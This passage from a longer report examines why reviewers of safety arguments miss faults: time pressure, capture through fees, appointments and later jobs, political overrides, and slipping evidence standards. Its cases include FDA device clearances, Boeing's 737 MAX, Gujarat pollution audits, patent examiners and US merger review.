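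Calendar dates avoid part of this problem. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, with no formal target to explain it. In a summary, Cohen and colleagues reported that December accounted for 18.6% of approvals across the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. An even spread would give about 8.5%. Drugs approved in these surges were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Dangerous drugs are not obviously more likely than others to be ready for a decision just before New Year. But officials may still leave their hardest cases until last, which could also explain the link.

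### Safety cases for infusion pumps

If time is short, a regulator could ask authors for arguments that are easier to review. The FDA tried something like this with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. The pumps had persistent problems, including software errors, failed alarms, and doses that were too large or too small. According to a 2014 notice in the Federal Register, the FDA believed that manufacturers could have prevented many of the resulting injuries by testing their designs better.

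In 2010 the FDA began asking infusion pump manufacturers to include a "safety assurance case" (its term for a safety case) in their 510(k) submissions. A normal submission might list hazards and report the results of an alarm test separately. In a safety assurance case, the manufacturer has to connect them by explaining, for example, that a blocked tube could deprive a patient of a drug, that a pressure sensor detects the blockage, and that the test shows the alarm sounds soon enough.

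Manufacturers found this difficult. By August 2010, an FDA branch chief was describing the first attempts as inadequate, as reported in The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*. The FDA ran a pilot with 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012, and summarised the results in FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*:

- manufacturers took more days to answer the FDA's questions;
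- the FDA cleared more pumps;
- manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions;
- the FDA's own review time did not change significantly.

The results on workload are encouraging. Reviewers did not need significantly longer to review an unfamiliar kind of document, and the manufacturers, who know their pumps best, spent the extra time. But the FDA published no figures with these findings and did not describe the submissions it compared with the 30.

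The pilot also can't show that the pumps became safer. The safety cases could have led to more clearances by helping manufacturers find and fix faults, or by helping reviewers understand sound designs. But a well-organised argument could also have made a poor design more persuasive, in which case the miss rate would have risen. To tell these explanations apart, the FDA would have needed to count failures among the cleared pumps in use, or to have other experts review the same designs without knowing its decision.

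Even if injuries had fallen, it would have been hard to credit the safety cases, because the FDA took other steps in the same period. It wrote to manufacturers about common design faults, offered to have its experts examine their software before they submitted anything, and began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers. The FDA later reported better inspection findings, but the inspections themselves could have led to the improvement.

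### What would more time cost?

With a fixed budget, more time for each case means fewer cases:

number of cases reviewed = budget / (hours per case × cost per hour)

An office that can pay for 1,900 hours of review can examine 100 applications at 19 hours each, or 50 at 38 hours each. If it chooses 38 hours, the other 50 applicants wait, and some of them have good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner got as much time per application as a junior (GS-7) examiner. They claim that examiners would reject more applications if they had more time, not that the present hours are wrong for the office's budget.

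The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that thorough examination wasn't worth paying for. Few patents are important enough to be licensed or litigated, so he considered it cheaper to examine all of them lightly and let judges look closely at the few that matter. Frakes and Wasserman disagree, roughly calculating that giving all examiners as much time as those at grade GS-7 get would save more in litigation than it would cost in wages.

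More time per case might also mean fewer rounds of review. Wasserman estimates that doubling examiners' hours would cut an average of 0.56 rounds from each application, because hurried examiners issue weak rejections that they have to redo later. With 430,000 applications a year and legal fees of about $2,500 per round, applicants would save roughly $600 million a year. This assumes that lawyers wouldn't charge more to answer better rejections. Lawyers' typical fees stayed flat or fell after examiners' hours increased in 2010, but that was only one increase, and it came during an economic slump.

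The case for more examination time is stronger for secondary drug patents, because an invalid patent can keep cheaper copies of a drug off the market. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that spending 50% more time examining one year's applications would bring generic competition forward by a combined 18.5 years, or about one year for each of 19 drugs. The savings to patients and insurers would far exceed the examiners' extra wages.

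Lemley's argument is weaker still for an oil platform. A court can cancel a bad patent, which mostly reverses the mistake, though the delay may be expensive. A bad safety case has no comparable remedy, because no competitor has a reason to sue over it and regulators rarely withdraw an acceptance. An accident may be the first thorough test of the argument, so a light first review saves money only if someone reviews the case again before an accident happens.

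The size of the patent effect may not carry over, however, because a platform's operator can't start up by default when the reviewer runs out of time. An overworked inspector can refuse or delay, so a staff shortage might lengthen the queue of operators instead of raising the miss rate. But as with patents, refusing takes more work than accepting, because reviewers have to justify their objections. Overworked reviewers therefore seem likely to lean somewhat towards acceptance, though no study has measured this for safety cases.

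Managers may also notice a backlog sooner than they notice poor decisions. In 2008 the Patent Office said its "biggest challenge" was cutting its waiting times and backlog. In 2015 its inspector general found that the office's policies for checking the quality of examiners' decisions were largely ineffective.

More staff won't help if their job doesn't include judging the argument. The health department officials who approved GAO's fictitious company were only checking that its forms were complete. With twice the time, they could have checked the forms more carefully and still approved the company.

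## Does it matter who pays, appoints or later hires the reviewer?

A reviewer with plenty of time and a clear duty to judge the argument may still have reasons to go easy on its author. Capture can work through four channels:

- *payment*, when the reviewer's income depends on the author;
- *appointment*, when the author picks the reviewer or can replace one who objects;
- *career prospects*, when the reviewer hopes to work for the author later;
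- *political pressure*, when the author persuades the reviewer's superiors to step in.

Reviewers may also come to share the author's outlook without gaining anything from it, because they rely on the author's engineers to explain how the product works. Several of these influences often act on the same reviewer, so it is hard to tell which one biased the review.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

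The best evidence on payment and appointment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures the plant's air and water pollution in three seasons and reports to the state pollution control board. On paper, the board can strip a dishonest auditor of certification, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

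Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had reason to doubt these audits before they began their study, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

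Working with the board, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
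- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors that they might.

Auditors' reports under the old system were largely false. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also favoured numbers slightly below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. They reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

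Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeat readings. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. At plants under the old system, about 44% of the repeat readings broke the limit but about 15% of the auditors' readings did, so auditors reported roughly 65% of violations as within the limit. Under the new system, they did so for about 14%. These estimates assume that the repeat readings were correct and that auditors rarely reported false violations.

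Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on plants assigned to them than on plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The difference also counts against the theory that auditors who work closely with clients inevitably come to share their views, since these firms could evidently report the truth when it was in their interest.

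The plants also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for some of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

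The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports mattered most to these plants because the board was likely to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

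### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them made auditors honest. The accuracy bonus may have helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began in the second year. But every plant in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this comparison wasn't randomised.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the reform would work well alone. Without checks, auditors might keep a higher fee or pass it back to the plant. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, they would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants could choose them for it.

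A regulator copying the reform could easily assign safety assessors at random and pay them from a common fund. The checks and the bonus would be harder to transfer. A pollution reading has a fairly definite right answer, which a second visitor can find with the same instrument, but two assessors of the same safety case might honestly disagree. A bonus for agreement could teach them to guess what their colleagues will say. Without the checks and the bonus, random assignment and a common fund might achieve much less.

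The results also cover only two years. Given longer, plants might have found ways to influence the people doing the checks.

### Paying a fee and choosing who gets it

Notified bodies and the FDA both take money from the manufacturers they review, but manufacturers can choose whom to pay only in Europe. That choice can do harm even if most reviewers are strict. Suppose nine of ten equal-sized reviewers miss 20% of bad arguments and the tenth misses 80%. If an official assigns the arguments at random, the overall miss rate is 26%. If authors choose, and those with bad arguments all find the lenient reviewer, the rate is 80%, even though no reviewer has become less careful. The lenient reviewer also earns more, which gives the others a reason to relax their standards. The reporters with the fake hip behaved much like an author looking for a lenient reviewer when they approached 14 notified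 bodies.

The EU's 2017 regulation makes it harder for a manufacturer to try one body after another, because it bans applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requires manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. But a manufacturer can still go to the most lenient body first. Competition between bodies has also been weaker at times, because the stricter requirements left too few designated bodies to meet demand. A body with a long queue has less need to please any one client, although its clients then complain about delays.

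In the US, a company that dislikes the FDA's questions can't take its fee to another regulator, and the FDA keeps the fee whether or not it approves the product. A single company therefore has little leverage. The industry as a whole has more, because every few years the FDA negotiates fees and performance goals with industry representatives before Congress renews the fee programme. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose much of its review budget.

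If the fees harm the FDA's judgement, they most likely do so through the deadlines that came with them rather than through favours to particular companies. Studies of drugs approved just before a deadline are consistent with this, but they can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the deadlines.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a company's own employees review the company's work on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, these employees check whether parts of a design meet the FAA's rules. Boeing pays them, and their promotions depend on it. Boeing also selected them when the 737 MAX was under review.

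The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set it off repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported that the documents Boeing submitted didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge Boeing's assessment properly. The FAA had also handed much of the review to authorised Boeing employees, and the panel saw signs that some of them were under undue pressure.

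The safety assessment's argument relied on a central assumption that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about the test, which cast doubt on the assumption, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. It also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

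These employees were close enough to the project to know about the weak assumption, which an outside reviewer might never have discovered. Their position gave them little reason to report it. But using only FAA staff wouldn't have solved the whole problem. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group of FAA employees that set pilot training requirements. (A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.) The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions.

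Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work, and company managers face penalties for interfering with those people. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a critical system.

An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first, so it kept some power over reviewers' careers.

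The FAA has since given Boeing some authority back. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing's employees from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. In September 2025 it let them resume for both models, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authority to review on the FAA's behalf, for three years from June 2025.

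### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

Government reviewers don't depend on the author for their salary, but they may hope to work for the author later. Patent examiners often leave to join law firms that file applications for inventors. In 2024, an examiner could expect to earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after about two years, while a newly qualified patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Examiners know which law firm filed each application because its name and address appear on the cover sheet of the examiners' letters.

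*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. In the 2024 revision, examiners who left for law firms granted patents to their future employers at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%.

Firms did especially well with the examiners they later hired, and the quality of their applications doesn't seem to explain why. Examiners may join good firms, which file better applications, but those firms should do well with every examiner. The economists therefore allowed for each firm's usual success rate with all examiners, and compared each examiner's decisions about the future employer with the same examiner's decisions about other firms. Examiners also couldn't easily have picked out the firms' best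 applications, because the office assigns applications almost at random.

An examiner might still apply for a job at a firm because its work impressed them. So Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal area as the firm that did. If examiners want to live in a certain place and don't know which firms there will have a vacancy, they have a reason to please all of them. With the same kinds of controls, examiners granted patents to these neighbouring firms about 5 percentage points more often.

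Examiners who later left the patent office were also more generous to firms near the university where they had studied, and they often took jobs in that area. They chose their university before they saw any applications, so the firms' work can't explain the choice. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Firms hired about three times as many examiners in 2005 as in the recession year of 2009.

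Finally, later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often than they cited other patents. Citations are the usual measure of patent quality, so if the favoured applications had been better, their patents should have been cited more. The measure is imperfect, but the favoured patents also kept broader claims, which suggests that the examiners had pushed back less.

Together these tests make the innocent explanation hard to defend, but they don't prove that anyone made a deal, since an examiner may just have learned not to annoy potential employers. Examiners who later left for law firms decided only 7% of the applications, so the effect on the patent system as a whole is limited, whereas a shortage of time affects every examiner.

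### Can the hope of a job make reviewers stricter?

An ambitious reviewer could try to impress future employers by being tough. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes several studies that support this idea. One study of more than 35,000 bank regulators found that those who left for the private sector tended to be stricter beforehand. Another found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, for private law firms had won tougher settlements than their colleagues. Those lawyers may have chosen easier cases, but the researchers had no data to check this. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) found stricter enforcement among senior US regulators who moved between government and business.

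These results don't necessarily conflict with the patent study, because a reviewer can be strict in general and still favour one firm. Elisabeth Kempf, an economist at Chicago Booth, found a similar pattern at credit rating agencies, where analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers overall but less accurate about the companies they went on to join. She had few cases of analysts rating their future employers, and thought the benefits of such moves might outweigh the harm.

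The balance may depend on what the employer wants from the person it hires. A law firm that defends companies in court wants someone who can win hard cases, so a lawyer gains from winning them. Leniency may do less harm to a patent examiner's job prospects. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that firms can read an examiner's responses to every application, not only their own. An examiner can therefore show skill on other firms' applications, or write a sophisticated account of an application's weaknesses and then grant it anyway.

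*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why jobs can work better than bribes as a reward for leniency. No court will enforce a promise to reward a regulator, so the regulator has to trust the firm. A bribe can't help build that trust with later regulators because it must stay secret. Hiring is public, so they can see that lenient colleagues got good jobs, and nobody has to propose a deal. It is also legal, and the firm can say it hired the person for their expertise. On this theory, the danger is greatest where the same firm comes back for review repeatedly, as a large oil operator or aircraft manufacturer does.

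### The HPE–Juniper settlement

An author who can't persuade the reviewers may be able to persuade their superiors. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a computing company, agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The Justice Department sued to block the deal a year later. HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest US suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. Together with Cisco, the leader, they had more than 70% of the market.

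The two sides settled in June 2025, less than two weeks before trial was due to start. A group of states then intervened and obtained documents and testimony about how the settlement came about. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) sets out what they found and HPE's reply.

According to the states, political access decided the outcome. HPE had hired three lobbyists with connections to the administration. Officials in the department's antitrust division rejected HPE's offer to license some of Juniper's software, and wanted the company to sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE then approached the department's chief of staff and its acting associate attorney general, who soon agreed to a settlement. It required HPE to license the software and sell Instant On, a product line aimed mainly at smaller businesses.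 The states' expert estimated that Instant On had 0.1% of the market in question.

Roger Alford, a senior official in the division, testified that its head, Gail Slater, told him one of the lobbyists had threatened to destroy her job if she didn't approve a settlement. The department fired Alford and another official, William Rinner, in July 2025, citing insubordination. Alford said he had learned the firing was punishment for objecting. Slater left in February 2026.

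In HPE's account of the same months, the division first seemed willing to accept a licence and then insisted on a sale, leaving the company "frustrated and confused". HPE also thought the division wasn't taking the deal's national security benefits seriously, so it appealed to more senior officials. It argued that it couldn't practicably separate the wireless business from the rest, that a larger HPE would compete better with Cisco, and that there was no side deal. The government's case also had weaknesses. The merged company would have about 27% of the market, below the 30% that the Supreme Court has treated as presumptively unlawful, and the division's staff may originally have recommended against suing.

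HPE largely wrote the department's reasons for accepting its merger settlement, so author and reviewer were not fully separate. When the department settles a merger case, it must publish a statement explaining the settlement's likely effect on competition. HPE sent the department a draft of this statement. Rinner testified that the department made no significant changes to it, apart from removing a promise by HPE not to raise prices.

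The judge approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, although HPE had failed to disclose some of its contacts with officials and the department had failed to disclose other remedies it had considered. Under the Tunney Act, the judge had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest, but couldn't reject it solely because of how the parties reached it. The judge also couldn't block the merger. If the court had rejected the settlement, the department could have dropped its case and let the merger stand with no conditions. The judge concluded that the settlement was worse for competition than stopping the merger, but better than letting it stand unconditionally.

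Gibson Dunn, HPE's law firm, says the ruling rejected each of the states' substantive challenges. That is a generous reading, because the judge also found that the sale of Instant On wouldn't fully remedy the loss of competition. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts doubt whether the act can still police such settlements. The states can still bring their own case against the merger, though HPE and Juniper have been combining their businesses in the meantime.

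Senior officials may legitimately overrule their staff, who are unelected and can be wrong. This case is troubling mainly because the public learned so little at the time about the officials' reasons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that without the states' intervention, the public would never have known that the department's leaders had overridden the antitrust staff.

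### The case for keeping reviewers close

Making reviewers independent of the manufacturers costs money. In March 2019, the FAA's acting administrator told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA would have to recruit many of those employees from the manufacturers, since few other people know how to assess an airliner. Hiring them would also take years, delaying new aircraft.

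Closeness also gives reviewers access to information. An employee who attends design meetings can object before anyone has built the part, and may hear about a worrying test that never reaches the official file. Outsiders have to negotiate for such information, as the AI evaluator METR does when it asks developers for internal data.

The hope of a later job can also help recruitment. De Chiara and Schwarz note that regulators may accept lower pay if they expect to earn more afterwards, and that the firms that hire them benefit from their expertise. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't conclude that examiners should have to wait before joining a law firm, because such a rule could discourage talented people from becoming examiners.

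Closeness can bias a reviewer even without an incentive. Chicago Booth describes a study of analysts who rated US state and city bonds. Those who had moved away from their home state tended to rate its bonds more favourably, perhaps out of fond memories. If so, rules about fees and future jobs wouldn't remove the bias, though assigning those bonds to an analyst from another state might.

De Chiara and Schwarz propose a compromise in which a regulator may take a job at a firm only after reporting evidence against it. Suppose a product would bring a firm £10 million and has a 10% chance of being unsafe, in which case it would cause £50 million of harm. Without further evidence, approval makes sense because the expected harm is only £5 million, so a captured regulator who finds evidence of danger can help the firm by keeping quiet. Under the proposed rule, the firm could not reward that silence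 with a job.

The rule would also bar honest experts who looked hard and found nothing. The model assumes that experts can hide unfavourable evidence but can't invent it. Almost anyone can find something to criticise in a long safety case, so a reviewer who wanted to stay eligible for the job could raise a few harmless objections and leave out the serious one.

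## Do standards of evidence slip over time?

A reviewer with plenty of time and nothing to gain from the author can still accept weaker evidence than a predecessor would have. The 510(k) route for medical devices is a good place to look for this drift because public records show which earlier device (the predicate) each new one relied on, so researchers can trace the comparisons back decades.

### How small differences add up

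Suppose a manufacturer designs an artificial hip that sheds slightly more metal debris than its predicate. The reviewer relies on a laboratory test that can't detect differences below 5%, so the test finds no difference and the FDA clears the hip. Another manufacturer then uses that hip as the predicate for one that is slightly worse again. If every generation sheds 5% more debris than the last, the seventh successor sheds about 41% more than the original, though no reviewer compared two hips that differed by more than 5%. Comparing the seventh successor directly with the original would have revealed the increase.

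In practice, some changes are improvements, which offset some of the damage. Differences accumulate only when something pushes most of them in the same direction, such as surgeons' preference for larger hip joints, which dislocate less often.

Researchers call this process *predicate creep*. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes it as a cycle in which the FDA repeatedly clears devices that differ slightly from their predicates in technology or in the part of the body they treat. The paper also discusses the *split predicate*, a faster way for a design to move away from anything tested. The manufacturer compares one feature of the new device with one predicate and another feature with a different predicate. Each feature may have a good record, but nobody has tried them together.

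### The ancestry of a metal hip

DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup, involved both. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg used FDA records to reconstruct its history in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The argument for the device worked like this:

1. DePuy claimed equivalence for three features: the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball, which was similar to earlier ones but larger. Each feature matched a predicate, but no earlier device had combined all three.
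2. Those predicates had themselves reached the market by comparison with older devices, and so on through 95 devices and more than five decades.
3. The chain ended at three metal hips that surgeons had used before 1976, when device regulation began. All three had long since disappeared from the market because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were having to redo an unusual number of operations that used the implant. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put its five-year rate of repeat surgery at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled it worldwide.

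Creep explains only part of this failure. The original hips were poor, so even a perfect copy would have been poor. Congress had also intended high-risk implants to go through *premarket approval*, a stricter route that requires clinical data. In 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the switch, but the FDA still hadn't finished in December 2012, and it didn't require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016. RAPS quotes the three researchers as saying that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the high rate of repeat surgery was apparent in the Australian data after nine months.

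Reviewers often had little other evidence to consider. The public summary for a Biomet hip system that the FDA cleared in December 2004 lists "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

The law also prevented reviewers from rejecting a comparison solely because they knew an ancestor device had failed. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found against it. In 2012 the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency had to accept such predicates.

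### Long chains are normal

Like the ASR XL, surgical meshes tend to have many ancestors. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Nearly all of the 400 older devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976.

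A manufacturer has to list only the immediate predicates, so a fault further back is easy to miss. Twelve of the 74 new meshes with known predicates descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious faults in design or materials. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years, long enough to become predicates. Zargar and Carr don't show that the 12 descendants inherited the faults, and later designers may have removed them. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, but the FDA's public database contained no clinical data for any of them.

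Chains of comparisons can also lead to a very different kind of device. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, through a network of 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories. Its ancestors include equipment for operating tables and probes that destroy tissue by freezing it. Looking for changes of category is a quick way to find where the technology or its use changed, but a change of category isn't evidence of danger. The robot may have been a good invention that needed testing beyond a comparison with earlier devices, and its manufacturer probably did some of that testing.

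### Do faulty predicates produce faulty devices?

Recalls offer a rough way to check whether standards slip. In the US, a recall can mean anything from a correction to removal from the market, and the FDA reserves *Class I* for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021 after clearance through the 510(k) route. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate with its own Class I recall.

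The 44% means little without a comparison, because some types of device are recalled often whatever their predicates. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also compared devices with at least one predicate that had a Class I recall with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

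An inherited design fault could explain the result, or a manufacturer with poor quality control may keep using its own products as predicates. Eric Henry, who advises manufacturers at the law firm King & Spalding, raises other possibilities in Schmitt's *Expert* (2023). A recall may result from a change to the device after clearance, or the manufacturer may have fixed the predicate's fault before anyone copied it. Henry also notes that a reviewer can't take account of a recall that hasn't happened yet.

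A larger study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018 (summarised by the University of Minnesota in *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, Medical Xpress, 2023). About 11% later had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. The risk was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none. But only about 280 devices (0.8%) were in the higher-risk group. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, refusing them would have prevented only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

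Everhart and colleagues also found that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls. The effect was small. When the newest predicate was one standard deviation older, the risk of a recall was 0.8 percentage points lower. They suggest that the risks of newer predicates may be less well understood because faults have had less time to appear. This weakens the case for a proposal the FDA considered in 2018, to draw public attention to devices whose predicates were more than ten years old. An old predicate that surgeons still use successfully may be a safer starting point than a new one at the end of a long chain of predicates.

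According to MedTech Dive, Kadakia and colleagues wanted stronger safeguards on the choice of predicates, whereas Everhart and colleagues said regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules. The 26 preventable recalls suggest that a ban might achieve little, though the most dangerous recalls could justify a narrower rule.

### Recalls after stricter review

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices that went through premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. We would expect the opposite if comparison with predicates were the main cause of recalls. Stricter review presumably didn't make the devices worse. Premarket approval covers the most dangerous products, such as implants that keep a patient's heart beating, so we can infer little about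 either set of reviewers from these figures.

In *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, which JAMA Health Forum published in August 2026, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues looked for warning signs of recalls among devices that had all gone through the stricter route. Of 193 devices approved between 2014 and 2023, about 35% had a serious recall by July 2025. According to Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, most features of the devices and their clinical studies didn't predict which devices would be recalled. Among the exceptions, life-supporting devices had more serious recalls, as did devices whose makers had to run a further study after approval.

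Most of the recalls had causes that existed before approval, such as design faults, so a reviewer could in principle have found them. But half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval, and the main clinical studies typically followed patients for only six to nine months. A fault that takes two years to appear won't show up in such a study. A recall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer made a mistake, and the results don't show whether standards rose or fell over the decade.

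Approved devices also change in small steps. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Creep may therefore be possible under premarket approval too, although the association might instead arise because manufacturers modify troublesome devices more often.

European reviewers may soon rely more on comparisons between devices. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* warns that proposed EU legislation would encourage makers of high-risk devices to use data from "similar" devices, so some new implants could reach patients without any clinical evidence of their own.

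### The same merger under three sets of guidelines

Merger reviewers write down part of their standard as numbers, which makes changes easier to see. The usual measure of concentration is the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

Take a market of six firms with shares of 30%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 10%:

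HHI = 30² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 2,050

If two of the smallest firms merge, a single 20² replaces two of the 10²s. The index rises by 200, to 2,250. US agencies have treated this merger differently over the years:

| Guidelines | When the agencies presume harm | The example |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | HHI above 1,800 after the merger, and a rise of more than 100 | Presumed harmful |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500, and a rise of more than 200 | No presumption, though such mergers "often warrant scrutiny" |
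| 2023 | HHI above 1,800, and a rise of more than 100 | Presumed harmful |

The 2023 guidelines also presume harm if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100, but the merged firm here has only 20%. In every version, the companies can try to rebut the presumption.

The agencies changed the thresholds openly both times, after asking for public comments. In 2010 they explained that the old numbers no longer described how they decided cases. Their practice had therefore changed before the guidelines did, without an announcement. In 2023 they said that experience and evidence since 2010 had persuaded them that the earlier thresholds were better.

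The economist John Kwoka tried to measure the change in practice, using the Federal Trade Commission's data on its merger investigations from 1996 to 2011. Of the mergers it investigated, the commission continued to challenge most of those that would leave very few competitors. In the late 1990s it also challenged a substantial minority of those that would leave five or more, as in the example, but between 2008 and 2011 it challenged none of them. Kwoka inferred that the commission had in effect stopped enforcing the law against this middle group.

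The data fit that inference but don't establish it, because they cover only mergers that companies proposed and the commission chose to investigate. Suppose the commission investigates 20 such mergers and challenges the six worst. If companies learn from this and stop proposing deals like those six, the commission will investigate the other 14 and challenge none, even though its standard hasn't changed. The number of competitors is also a crude guide to harm. Two firms in a market of six may be each other's closest rivals or may barely compete, and economists got better at telling the difference during these years.

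Kwoka also used studies of prices after past mergers to argue that US agencies had allowed too many harmful deals. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the commission, replied that those studies covered too few mergers in too few industries to support such a broad conclusion. They worked for the agency Kwoka was criticising, but their objection to the sample is fair.

### From two drug trials to one

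For decades, the FDA generally expected companies to provide evidence of a new drug's effectiveness from two *pivotal trials*, the main clinical studies of whether a drug works. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020) found in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* that at least two pivotal trials supported 81% of approved uses in 1995–1997, 60% in 2005–2007 and 53% in 2015–2017.

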